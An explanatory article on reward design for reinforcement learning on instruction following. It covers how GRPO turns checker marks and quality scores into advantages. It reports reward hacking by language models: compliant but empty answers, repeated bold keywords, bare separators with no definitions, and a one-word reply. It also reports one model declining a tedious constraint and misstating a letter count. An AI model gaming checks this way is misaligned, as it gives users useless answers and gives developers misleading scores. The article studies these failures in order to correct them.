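# Combining constraint checkers with response-quality scores in reinforcement learning

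## Constraint checkers, quality scores and how training uses them

Developers use reinforcement learning to make large language models follow instructions more exactly. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For example, the prompt "Write a recipe for tiramisu. Use under 200 words." contains a request (write a recipe) and a constraint (under 200 words). The response "Tiramisu is a classic Italian dessert that everyone loves." meets the constraint but isn't a recipe. A 240-word response that lists the ingredients with quantities and explains the steps in order answers the request well but breaks the constraint.

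A program that counts words accepts the first response and rejects the second, but most cooks would prefer the second. Every method that combines a constraint check with a quality score needs a rule for rewarding responses like these. The hope is to steer the model towards a third response, a working recipe in 150 words.

The nine-word reply is made up, but strong models do produce similar responses. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. The prompt required exactly five numbers in the response, and the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check. Three language models graded the response's quality at an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to the same request without the constraint. Literal compliance means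 passing the check with a response that does not properly answer the request.

### What a checker takes in and returns

A constraint checker is a program that takes a response and the settings of one constraint (here, the 200-word limit) and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. It does not take the request as input. For a word limit, the program only splits the text at its spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with the limit.

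*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later collections with 25 types of checkable constraint, including word counts, required and forbidden keywords, numbers of bullet points, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. Later collections include stranger constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), one requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another requires two declarative sentences for every question. Each type needs its own checker, but a language model can write the checkers. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted the constraints from a prompt, wrote a Python script for each one, and repaired any script that crashed.

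Checkers sometimes misjudge even the narrow constraints they are built to test. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks break the string match and a correct response fails. They therefore add a second, "loose" score, which also checks versions of the response with common formatting, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and counts a pass if any version passes. But the loose score can pass incorrect responses. For example, a response that is over its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. Because strict and loose results are not interchangeable, papers state which they report.

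A short program can't check some constraints, such as whether a text is polite. For these, *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model to decide whether the response meets the constraint, and records the answer as 1 or 0 like any other check.

### Scoring several constraints at once

Suppose the tiramisu prompt also forbids commas and requires the closing words "Buon appetito". Three checkers now return three marks, and there are two usual ways to turn *n* marks *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ into one score:

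- all-or-nothing: *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ, which is 1 only if every constraint passes
- fraction satisfied: (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

A recipe that has the right length and the right ending but contains commas scores 0 on the first and 2/3 on the second.

All-or-nothing is the sterner test and the more common headline figure. The usual argument for it, which Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, repeat, is that a response which breaks one constraint of a strict template is often unusable. The score falls quickly as constraints accumulate: a model that meets each constraint nine times in ten, independently, meets ten of them together only about 35% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it satisfied 83.6% of individual constraints but all the constraints of only 76.9% of prompts. (Their per-constraint figure pools every constraint in the benchmark,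 so it differs slightly from an average of each prompt's fraction.)

Training more often uses the fraction, because a response that meets three of five constraints then earns more than one that meets two. Yoon, Salmani-Zarchi, Guo and their colleagues all use it as the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues instead add up the marks, with optional weights, and do not divide by *n*. Reinforcement learning for instruction following with rewards from checkers is called IF-RLVR, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

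### Where a quality score comes from

Response quality, meaning how well a response answers the request, needs something that takes in both texts. One option is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label from a person or an AI saying which is better. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

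P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training adjusts the network until the better response of each pair tends to get the higher score. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 9 and 7 or 1 and −1. The scale therefore has no natural zero, no upper limit and no pass mark. A raw score of 7 means little unless it is compared with the same reward model's scores for other responses. For the reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues used, 7 was roughly the average.

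The other option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess the response. It can give a rating on a fixed scale, answer yes or no to a question such as "does this response answer the request?", or mark the items of a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues ask the judge for an integer from 1 to 10 and list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as criteria. Their instructions also mention conformity to the constraints, which would mix constraint-following into the quality score, but they removed the constraint from the prompt they gave the judge. Yoon and colleagues reuse the wording to rate the response as an answer to the request alone. A judge that does see the constraint may mark the 240-word recipe down for its length, so that the constraint affects both the checker's result and the quality score.

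Either source takes more compute than a checker, since a second network has to process every response during training. Quality scores also did too poorly in tests from early 2025 to make the checker unnecessary. Peng and colleagues tested whether reward models and LLM judges could pick the compliant response from each of 444 pairs, in which one response met all the constraints and the other broke at least one. On the 264 pairs where the worse response broke exactly one constraint, the reward model ArmoRM chose correctly 59.5% of the time and GPT-4o 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the reward models and judges they compared exceeded 65%. Their own system, which adds generated checkers and a fact-checking step to ArmoRM, reached 78%. Those models are old now, and some of the constraints in the test concern style, which no program can check, but a score trained on general preferences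 is still poorly suited to checking constraints such as word counts.

### From rewards to training: GRPO

The model being trained is called the policy. Most of the work on IF-RLVR trains it with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematical problems. Older methods trained an additional network to estimate the expected reward on each prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 in most of their runs, and Yoon and colleagues sampled 8.

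Each response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm applies this one number to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable and a negative one less probable. A separate term in the objective, the KL penalty, keeps the policy near the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The penalty grows as the two models' output probabilities diverge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger coefficient β on this term keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

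In this example, the word-count checker is the only source of reward for four responses to the tiramisu prompt. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Response | Answers the request? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-word sentence | No | 1 | +1 |
| 240-word recipe | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| 150-word recipe | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| 230 words on the dessert's history | No | 0 | −1 |

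Training reinforces the useless sentence and the ideal recipe equally, and it discourages the long recipe and the history lesson equally.

The problem gets worse when fewer responses pass. If the third response had been 210 words long, only the nine-word sentence would have passed. The mean would drop to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, giving the sentence an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The emptiest response in the group would get the strongest reinforcement, because a passing response gets a larger advantage when passes are rare.

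Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the combined effect of these advantages when rewards are 0 or 1, leaving aside the KL penalty and a rule that limits the size of updates. If *k* of *G* responses pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. The training step for that prompt is this standard deviation multiplied by a direction that points from the average failing response towards the average passing one. The policy therefore moves towards whatever the passing responses have in common, which includes being short and empty if they tend to be so.

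If all four responses pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. The reward then has no effect on the policy, which only the KL penalty can still change. An even split gives the largest multiplier.

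Unanimous groups, in which all responses pass or all fail, are common. If each response passes with probability *p*, a group of *G* responses is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a group of eight and a 90% pass rate, this is 43%. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. The share of prompts on which every response passes also rises as a model improves, so *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards those that produce unanimous groups.

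Fractional rewards make ties rarer but don't eliminate them. If all four responses in a group meet two of three constraints, they have equal rewards and zero advantages, even if they break different constraints. Summing the marks instead of averaging them, as Pyatkin and colleagues do, gives the same advantages when the weights are equal, because all responses in a group face the same *n* constraints and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor *n*. This holds only when the checkers are the sole source of reward.

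A quality score is also most obviously useful when every response passes the checker. Four responses under 200 words may range from a good recipe to a single sentence, but all four get the same result from the checker.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments on combined rewards. Two measure constraint satisfaction, the share of constraints or of prompts that the checkers pass:

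- **IFEval**, by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts built from their 25 constraint types.
- **IFBench**, by Pyatkin and colleagues, has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that do not appear in IFEval, so it tests whether a model copes with constraints it has not practised.

The other two measure response quality by having an LLM judge compare a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model, and neither runs a constraint checker:

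- **AlpacaEval 2** covers 805 instructions and reports how often the judge prefers the model's response; Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction that estimates the win rate if both responses had the same length.
- **Arena-Hard**, by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, uses 500 difficult prompts from real users and a five-point preference scale, with each comparison run in both orders.

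The length correction matters for any work on constraints that shorten responses. When Dubois and colleagues prompted the same GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be verbose, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction, and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2025 are called IFBench. One is the set of 444 response pairs on which Peng and colleagues tested reward models, and its scores measure a grader's accuracy. From here on, IFBench always means the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, where a score is the share of prompts on which a model's response passes the checkers.

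## What happens to answers when only the checker is rewarded

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models that it had trained partly with rewards from constraint checkers. The developers' sample outputs from a model trained with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) show how these rewards affected answers. Each prompt combined the request "Measure the length of the given object in cm. Pen." with a different constraint. When the prompt required the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", the model wrote only those two words. When it required 14 uses of the letter e, the model wrote fourteen e's in a row. When it required five paragraphs separated by a divider, the model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five.

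A model trained with a stronger penalty, β = 0.1, gave a plausible length for the pen but followed the constraints less well. It declined to write a rare word 25 times, saying this would be tedious. In its answer to the letter constraint, it said that the letter e appeared 14 times, when it appeared 15 times. Its five-paragraph response was as empty as before.

The Tülu 3 team dealt with this over-optimization by stopping training once general capabilities began to degrade. *IFDecorator* (2025) later objected that early stopping only trades constraint-following against general performance without fixing the cause. An empty response that passes the checker still receives full reward.

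### A longer run on an 8B Tülu model

In July 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues published a run that went much further. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) stage, which trains a model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained it with GRPO, using checkers as the only source of reward. The table compares the result with the starting model and with the Tülu 3 model the institute released. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

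| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| Checker-only training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Checker-only training raised IFEval by 11.1 points and IFBench by 19.1, but lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 12.2. That drop is over a third of the starting win rate, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. The drop is also more than half of what preference training had added, since the model had scored only 12.4 before DPO. The mathematics and knowledge scores fell much less. Those tests grade only whether the final answer is right, so a badly explained answer can still get full marks.

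The released Tülu 3 made the opposite trade. It gained 1.3 points on IFEval and lost nothing on AlpacaEval 2. (Its reinforcement learning also covered mathematics, so the two runs differ in more than the stopping point.)

AlpacaEval 2 consists of ordinary instructions with no added constraints, so the difficulty of obeying a constraint while answering can't explain the drop in score. The checker-trained model had therefore become worse at answering requests in general.

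Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had received no instruction training. It reached 53.7 on IFBench, well above the Tülu model, but won only 1.1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. This shows that a model can score well on IFBench while answering requests very poorly. It doesn't show that the training made the answers worse, because there is no earlier AlpacaEval 2 score to compare with.

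The paper's example of an over-optimized response comes from a mathematics prompt. A shop sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and sells 25 more pots for every yuan off the price, and the prompt asks what price cut maximizes the daily profit. A cut of *x* yuan gives a profit of (40 − *x*)(20 + 25*x*), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when *x* = 19.6. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The response repeats the five required words in bold over and over and never mentions a price. It could have answered the question within these constraints, since a long worked solution has room for all five words.

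To check for a wider pattern, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered each prompt with the constraint removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, it rated the starting model's responses higher than the checker-trained model's. To address this, they proposed adding a reward model's score to the reward.

### Frontier models and the OLMo 3 pairs

These were small models by current standards. In October 2026 Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in frontier models. They ran IFBench's checkers on each model's responses. To measure quality, they had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well the responses answered the requests, from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings. Models that met more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Every model they tested both with and without constraints answered well when given the request alone. Adding a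 constraint lowered quality most in the models that met the most constraints.

Some of this would happen even with ideal models. A model that ignores a hard constraint gives its usual answer and keeps its quality score, while a model that follows the constraint may give a worse answer because it has to write within it. Comparing different models therefore can't show that training on checkers caused the difference in quality.

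DeepSeek V4 Pro's response of five bare numbers is harder to justify, because the model could surely have used exactly five numbers and still kept most of the explanation it gave without the constraint. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing AI models, measures instruction following only by whether responses satisfy IFBench's constraints, so it counts a response like this as a success.

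Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which removes the differences between companies' models. They used three pairs from OLMo 3, a later open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, each with one version saved after DPO and one saved after the reinforcement learning that followed. In all three pairs, the later version had higher constraint satisfaction and lower response quality.

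The checkers were only one part of that training, however. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning mixed instruction following with mathematics, code and general chat, and that it used no KL penalty. The paper also reports that dropping the penalty did not cause over-optimization. The lower quality scores on IFBench suggest some over-optimization on constrained prompts, but they don't show how much of it came from the checkers rather than from the other tasks or the missing penalty.

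### Controlled runs in five settings

Yoon and colleagues therefore trained their own models with checkers as the only reward. They used five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning trace before the answer, and the 8B Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues had started from. They trained on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and set the KL coefficient to 0.001.

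When only the checker was rewarded, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93. Response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. Matched runs that added a bonus based on the model's own likelihoods ended with an average quality of 4.59, so the decline came from the checker-only reward rather than from reinforcement learning on these prompts in general.

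One IFBench prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B defined all four terms but ignored the list format. That answer failed the check and got a quality score of 5. After training, the model wrote the four terms with the right separators but no definitions, which passed the check and got a quality score of 1.

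Quality fell most on constraints that govern individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. The starting models did worst on these constraints, and training improved compliance with them the most, but it also made the responses much shorter. Across all of IFBench, Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

This may be because each extra word is another chance to break a constraint of this kind. If each word independently complies 98% of the time, a 20-word response passes 67% of the time and a 200-word response only 2% of the time. GRPO gives large advantages to passing responses when passes are rare, and here the passing responses would mostly be short. A minimum length removes the incentive to be brief, but the model can then pad its response, as it did with the flower shop.

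A stronger KL penalty does not get around the trade-off. Yoon and colleagues tried seven values of β on Qwen3-1.7B, which started with a constraint satisfaction of 22.22 and a quality score of 3.98:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |

At β = 0.05, the largest value tested, the answers were as good as before training, but almost all of the gain in constraint satisfaction was lost. The penalty discourages departures from the reference policy whether or not they improve the answer. Tülu 3's pen samples show the same trade-off, although the two groups' β values are not directly comparable because their training set-ups differed.

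### How much of the loss a constraint makes unavoidable

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. One IFBench constraint requires the model to output a given sentence and "ignore all other requests". Another requires it to repeat the request with one word changed and "not answer the actual request". A response that follows either one perfectly deserves a low score as an answer to the request. Other constraints allow an answer but make it worse. If a tiramisu recipe can't repeat any word, it can use "the" only once, and even the best recipe under that rule will read strangely.

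Pyatkin and colleagues say that they checked the benchmark by hand to avoid prompts on which a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both, but their published list of constraint types includes the two above. At least three of the 29 constraint types that they wrote for training also tell the model to copy text instead of carrying out the request. Training on these types rewards the model for ignoring requests. That is correct for these prompts, but the model might learn to ignore requests in other prompts too. Neither they nor Yoon and colleagues report how leaving out these types affects quality.

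In both groups' before-and-after comparisons, the judge receives the request without the constraint, so it may mark a response down for strange wording or an odd layout that the constraint required.

Three quantities help to separate the possible causes. For a given prompt, let *F* be the quality of the model's answer to the request alone, *B* the best quality that it could reach while passing the check, and *T* the quality of the trained model's passing response. Then:

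*F* − *T* = (*F* − *B*) + (*B* − *T*)

The first bracket is the loss caused by the constraint, including any marks the judge deducts because it isn't shown the constraint. The second is avoidable loss. Neither group measured *B*, so we can't work out the size of each part from the total drop from *F* to *T*.

The prompts that the model already passed before training give a partial answer. Yoon and colleagues found that quality on these prompts fell by an average of 1.26 points, even though the trained model passed them again. Newly met constraints can't explain the drop, because there were none. The earlier response already reflected any quality lost to meeting the constraint, and it shows that the model could reach that quality while passing, so *B* is at least that high. Hiding the constraint from the judge also matters less here, since both responses obeyed it and the judge saw no explanation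 for either. Prompts that forbid an answer should add little to the average drop, because a passing response to them scores badly both before and after training.

In one case, the user asked what a Python function does and asked that no word appear more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7. The model trained only on checkers answered with the single word "config", which also passed but scored 1.

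The average does not show how common such collapses are. If a fifth of responses lost six points and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 1.2. It could fall by the same amount if every answer became slightly less detailed. The judge's criteria include depth, so a shorter explanation would score lower even if it were correct.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass. This figure is more ambiguous. Breaking the constraint may have made the earlier response better, so part of the drop may come from complying with it. The matched runs with the likelihood bonus lost only 0.28 points on the prompts where they turned a failure into a pass, which suggests that complying need not lower quality much. But those runs met fewer constraints overall, and the ones they newly met may have been easier.

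The trained model still failed the check on about 55% of the prompts, and quality must also have fallen on many of these. If the five settings are pooled, the published averages imply a drop of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points on this group. Successful compliance can't explain that drop, although some of the responses may have lost content in a failed attempt to comply.

Benchmarks that include the constraints in the judge's criteria avoid the problem of hiding them. Yoon and colleagues used three of these, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which have nine metrics in total. Across the five settings, checker-only training improved on the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Scores on ComplexBench's utility metric, which covers how useful and factual an answer is, fell in all five settings.

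The drop in utility varied widely. Qwen3-1.7B lost 10.2 points without a reasoning trace and 4.0 with one. Qwen3-4B lost 7.7 points without a trace and 0.7 with one, and the version with a trace also accounted for six of the 14 improvements. Reasoning before answering may help a model satisfy a constraint without abandoning the request. But the runs with reasoning also used a higher learning rate and a longer response limit, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

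## Adding, multiplying and gating two rewards

A quality score can be included in the reward in several ways, and the choice determines which flawed responses training encourages. Four responses to the tiramisu prompt, which has a 200-word limit, show the differences. *V* is the checker's mark, and *q* is a judge's rating of quality out of 10.

| Response | *V* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| A: 150-word recipe | 1 | 8 |
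| B: bare list of ingredients, no quantities or steps | 1 | 3 |
| C: 240-word recipe | 0 | 9 |
| D: 230 words on the dessert's history | 0 | 2 |

A should clearly come first, and D has nothing to recommend it. The difficult cases are B, which is poor but compliant, and C, which is good but 40 words too long. Five rules cover most of the ways to combine *V* and *q*:

- weighted sum: *wV* + (1 − *w*)*q*/10, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1
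- product: *V* × *q*/10
- gate plus bonus: 1 plus a bonus that grows with *q* if the check passes, otherwise 0
- threshold bonus with penalty: if the check passes, *V* + 1 for a *q* above 7 and *V* − 0.5 for a *q* of 7 or less; otherwise 0
- logical AND: 1 if the check passes and a judge also says yes, the response answers the request; otherwise 0

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) computes the gate's bonus by standardizing the quality scores within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and then applying the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1. Here the mean quality is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 3.04, so A has a standardized score of +0.82 and a bonus of 0.69, while B has a standardized score of −0.82 and a bonus of 0.31.

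The threshold rule and its values of +1 and −0.5 come from Pyatkin and colleagues. Their cut-off of 7 is on a reward model's open-ended scale, whereas 7 here means 7 out of 10. *IFDecorator* uses the AND rule. In this example, the judge outputs "yes" for the two recipes, A and C.

The table gives the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages, with equal weights (*w* = 0.5) in the sum.

| Rule | Rewards for A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
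|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted sum | 0.90, 0.65, 0.45, 0.10 | +1.28 | +0.43 | −0.26 | −1.45 |
| Product | 0.80, 0.30, 0, 0 | +1.61 | +0.08 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Gate plus bonus | 1.69, 1.31, 0, 0 | +1.24 | +0.73 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Threshold with penalty | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| AND | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

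With these settings, every rule except the AND scores B above C, and the AND gives both the same low score. The sign of the advantage also matters. The gate gives B an advantage of +0.73, so training makes bare lists of ingredients more likely, though it reinforces proper recipes more strongly. The threshold rule and the AND make bare lists less likely, and the product gives B an advantage close to zero.

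### How many quality points a pass is worth

The weighted sum is the only one of the five that can prefer C. B earns *w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) and C earns 0.9(1 − *w*), so B comes out ahead when

*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.9(1 − *w*)

*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*)

*w* > 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375

If the checker's weight falls below 0.375, C scores higher than B. Passing the check adds as much reward as 10*w* / (1 − *w*) points of quality. That is 2.5 points at *w* = 0.2 and 6 points at *w* = 0.375, which is the gap between C and B. At *w* = 0.5 it is 10 points, the whole quality scale, so no failing response can outrank a passing one.

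B's advantage is positive when *w* is above 0.33, and C's is positive when *w* is below 0.41. Between these values, training reinforces both the bare list and the overlong recipe. No weight discourages both in this group, because the average of their rewards is never below the group's mean. A developer who wants neither has to use a different rule.

The sum does distinguish between failing responses, unlike the other four rules. C is a much better answer than D, and the sum gives C an advantage of −0.26 and D an advantage of −1.45, while the other rules give both the same advantage. But if all four responses were too long, the check wouldn't affect the sum's advantages, and training would reinforce the best overlong recipe. The other rules would give every response an advantage of 0.

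The weight is also hard to interpret unless the two scores have known ranges. A reward model's raw scores might differ by 0.5 across the responses to one prompt and by 8 across those to another. If a developer adds these scores to *V* with a fixed weight, a pass is decisive on the first prompt and almost irrelevant on the second. Even with fixed ranges, a score's influence can change during training as its spread within each group changes.

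### When a poor response is the only one that passes

The product, the gate and the threshold rule all withhold the quality reward from failing responses. Their effect on B depends on the other responses in the group.

If A had run to 210 words and failed the check, B would be the only passing response. The product would give B 0.3, the gate 1.31 and the threshold rule 0.5, and all three would give the other responses 0. B's advantage would be +1.73 under each of these rules, the same as if it were an excellent recipe. Only the AND would not reinforce it. This case matters in practice because passes are rarest on hard constraints, where checker-only training damages quality most.

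Each rule needs different company before it discourages B:

- Under the product, a passing response gets a negative advantage if its quality is below the group's pass rate times the average quality of the passing responses. In the original group this is 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75, and B's quality of 3 is just above it.
- Under the threshold rule, a poor passing response gets a negative advantage only if the group has fewer than three failures for every good pass. The original group has two failures and one good pass.
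- Under the gate, almost the whole group has to pass. If all four responses had passed with the same quality ratings, B's advantage would have been −0.85.

The gate is the most lenient because a pass alone is worth 1 and the bonus is always less than 1. Standardized scores mostly lie between −2 and 2, which gives bonuses from about 0.12 to 0.88. The bonus therefore ranks the passing responses but rarely makes one compare poorly with a failing response. The gate suits a model that already passes most checks.

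A larger penalty would make the threshold rule stricter. With *V* − 1.5 instead of *V* − 0.5, B would earn −0.5, less than a response that fails the check earns. The rule would then rank C above B, but it would also rank D above B, even though D neither answers the request nor meets the limit.

The threshold rule and the AND also discard information. Under the threshold rule, a passing response rated 6.9 earns the same as one rated 2. The AND discards more, because it gives the overlong recipe, the bare list and the history lesson the same reward, so training gets no signal that C only needs to be 40 words shorter. Rewarded responses are also rarer. If 30% of responses pass the check and the judge approves 30% of those, only 9% of all responses earn a reward. A group of eight then has no rewarded response 47% of the time, compared with 6% for the checker alone.

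### Giving the quality score a zero

The product rule cannot use a reward model's raw output, because that output has no natural zero. If B's raw score were −2, the product would be −2, which is less than the 0 that a response earns for failing the check.

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) solves this by comparing each response with a baseline response to the same prompt, either a reference answer from existing data or an output of the reference policy. The method subtracts the baseline's score from the response's score and applies the sigmoid. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that the response beats the baseline, so it lies between 0 and 1 and has the same meaning on every prompt. The reward is this probability if the response satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise, which is the product rule. The constraint judges can be programs or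 language models.

They call the whole method Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), and it includes two other ways to train on the same judgments. One, a version of DPO, pairs the highest-scoring response that passes with the lowest-scoring response that fails. In the tiramisu group these are A and D, so B and C have no effect on training. The other fine-tunes the model only on the highest-scoring response that passes. Both would still select B if only B passed.

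With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, CGPO beat PPO (the older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies) by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 2% on IFEval. These gains don't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards, since CGPO also gives each kind of task its own judges and training settings. Later work on reasoning adopted CGPO, including *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) and *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025). The second paper chose it because its modular design makes it easy to add more constraints.

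Another transformation keeps the sum but makes it behave more like an AND. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding raw scores lets a strength in one property make up for a weakness in another. They compare two responses scored by two reward models. One has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each property. The other has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. The raw scores, measured relative to the reference, are the logarithms of the odds:

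- 90% and 90%: 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39
- 45% and 99%: −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39

(The parts are rounded.) The sum can't tell the balanced response from the lopsided one. The proposed remedy is to replace each score *r* with

*u* = log(1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *r*_ref)))

where *r*_ref is the reference's score. This *u* is the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property. The balanced response has a probability of 0.81 and the lopsided one 0.45.

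The transformed score also flattens out above the reference. With raw scores, a response with a 99.9% chance of beating the reference would become about ten times as likely relative to one with a 99% chance. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. Training therefore concentrates on poor responses and pushes less toward extreme scores from an imperfect reward model.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transformed sum on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a small PaLM 2 model. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. It also won more often when they left the model unchanged and used the combined score only to pick the best of several samples, which suggests that part of the gain comes from the AND-like behaviour. The benefit of the transformation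 depended on the choice of reference. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw scores.

That experiment had no constraint checkers, and a checker's mark of 0 does not fit the formula well. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a developer would have to replace 0 with a small number. If failing responses count as 0.01 and *q*/10 stands for the probability that the answer is good, B's GRPO advantage in the tiramisu group is +0.77, slightly more than with the gate. The penalty for failing the check is so large that B, a bare list of ingredients, looks good by comparison.

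### Partial credit can open the gate

When a prompt has several constraints and the reward gives partial credit, *V* can take values other than 0 and 1, so a gate needs a rule for when to open. In Pyatkin and colleagues' formula, *V* is the sum of the marks and the gate opens whenever *V* is above 0. A response that meets only one of five constraints can therefore receive the quality bonus.

The next table applies the threshold rule to a prompt with five equally weighted constraints. It compares adding the marks, as the paper does, with averaging them.

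| Constraints met | Good answer, marks added | Poor answer, marks added | Good answer, marks averaged | Poor answer, marks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Once a quality bonus is included, the choice between adding and averaging the constraint marks can change which answer is preferred. If the marks are added, a poor answer that meets all five constraints earns 4.5 and beats a good answer that meets three. If they are averaged, the same poor answer earns 0.5 and loses to a good answer that meets only one.

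Adding the marks also makes quality matter less as prompts include more constraints. The difference between a good and a poor answer is always 1.5, but the constraints can contribute 1 point on a prompt with one constraint and 5 on a prompt with five. Averaging avoids this, but oddly, a poor answer that meets one or two of the five constraints then earns less than one that meets none.

If one of the constraints is very easy, such as a ban on commas in a one-line reply, nearly every response passes the gate. The rule then works like adding the two rewards, so a high quality score can make up for broken constraints.

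One fix is to open the gate only when a response meets every constraint, as Wang, Lee and colleagues do. But such responses become rare as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, independently, 23% of groups of eight responses will contain none that meets all five.

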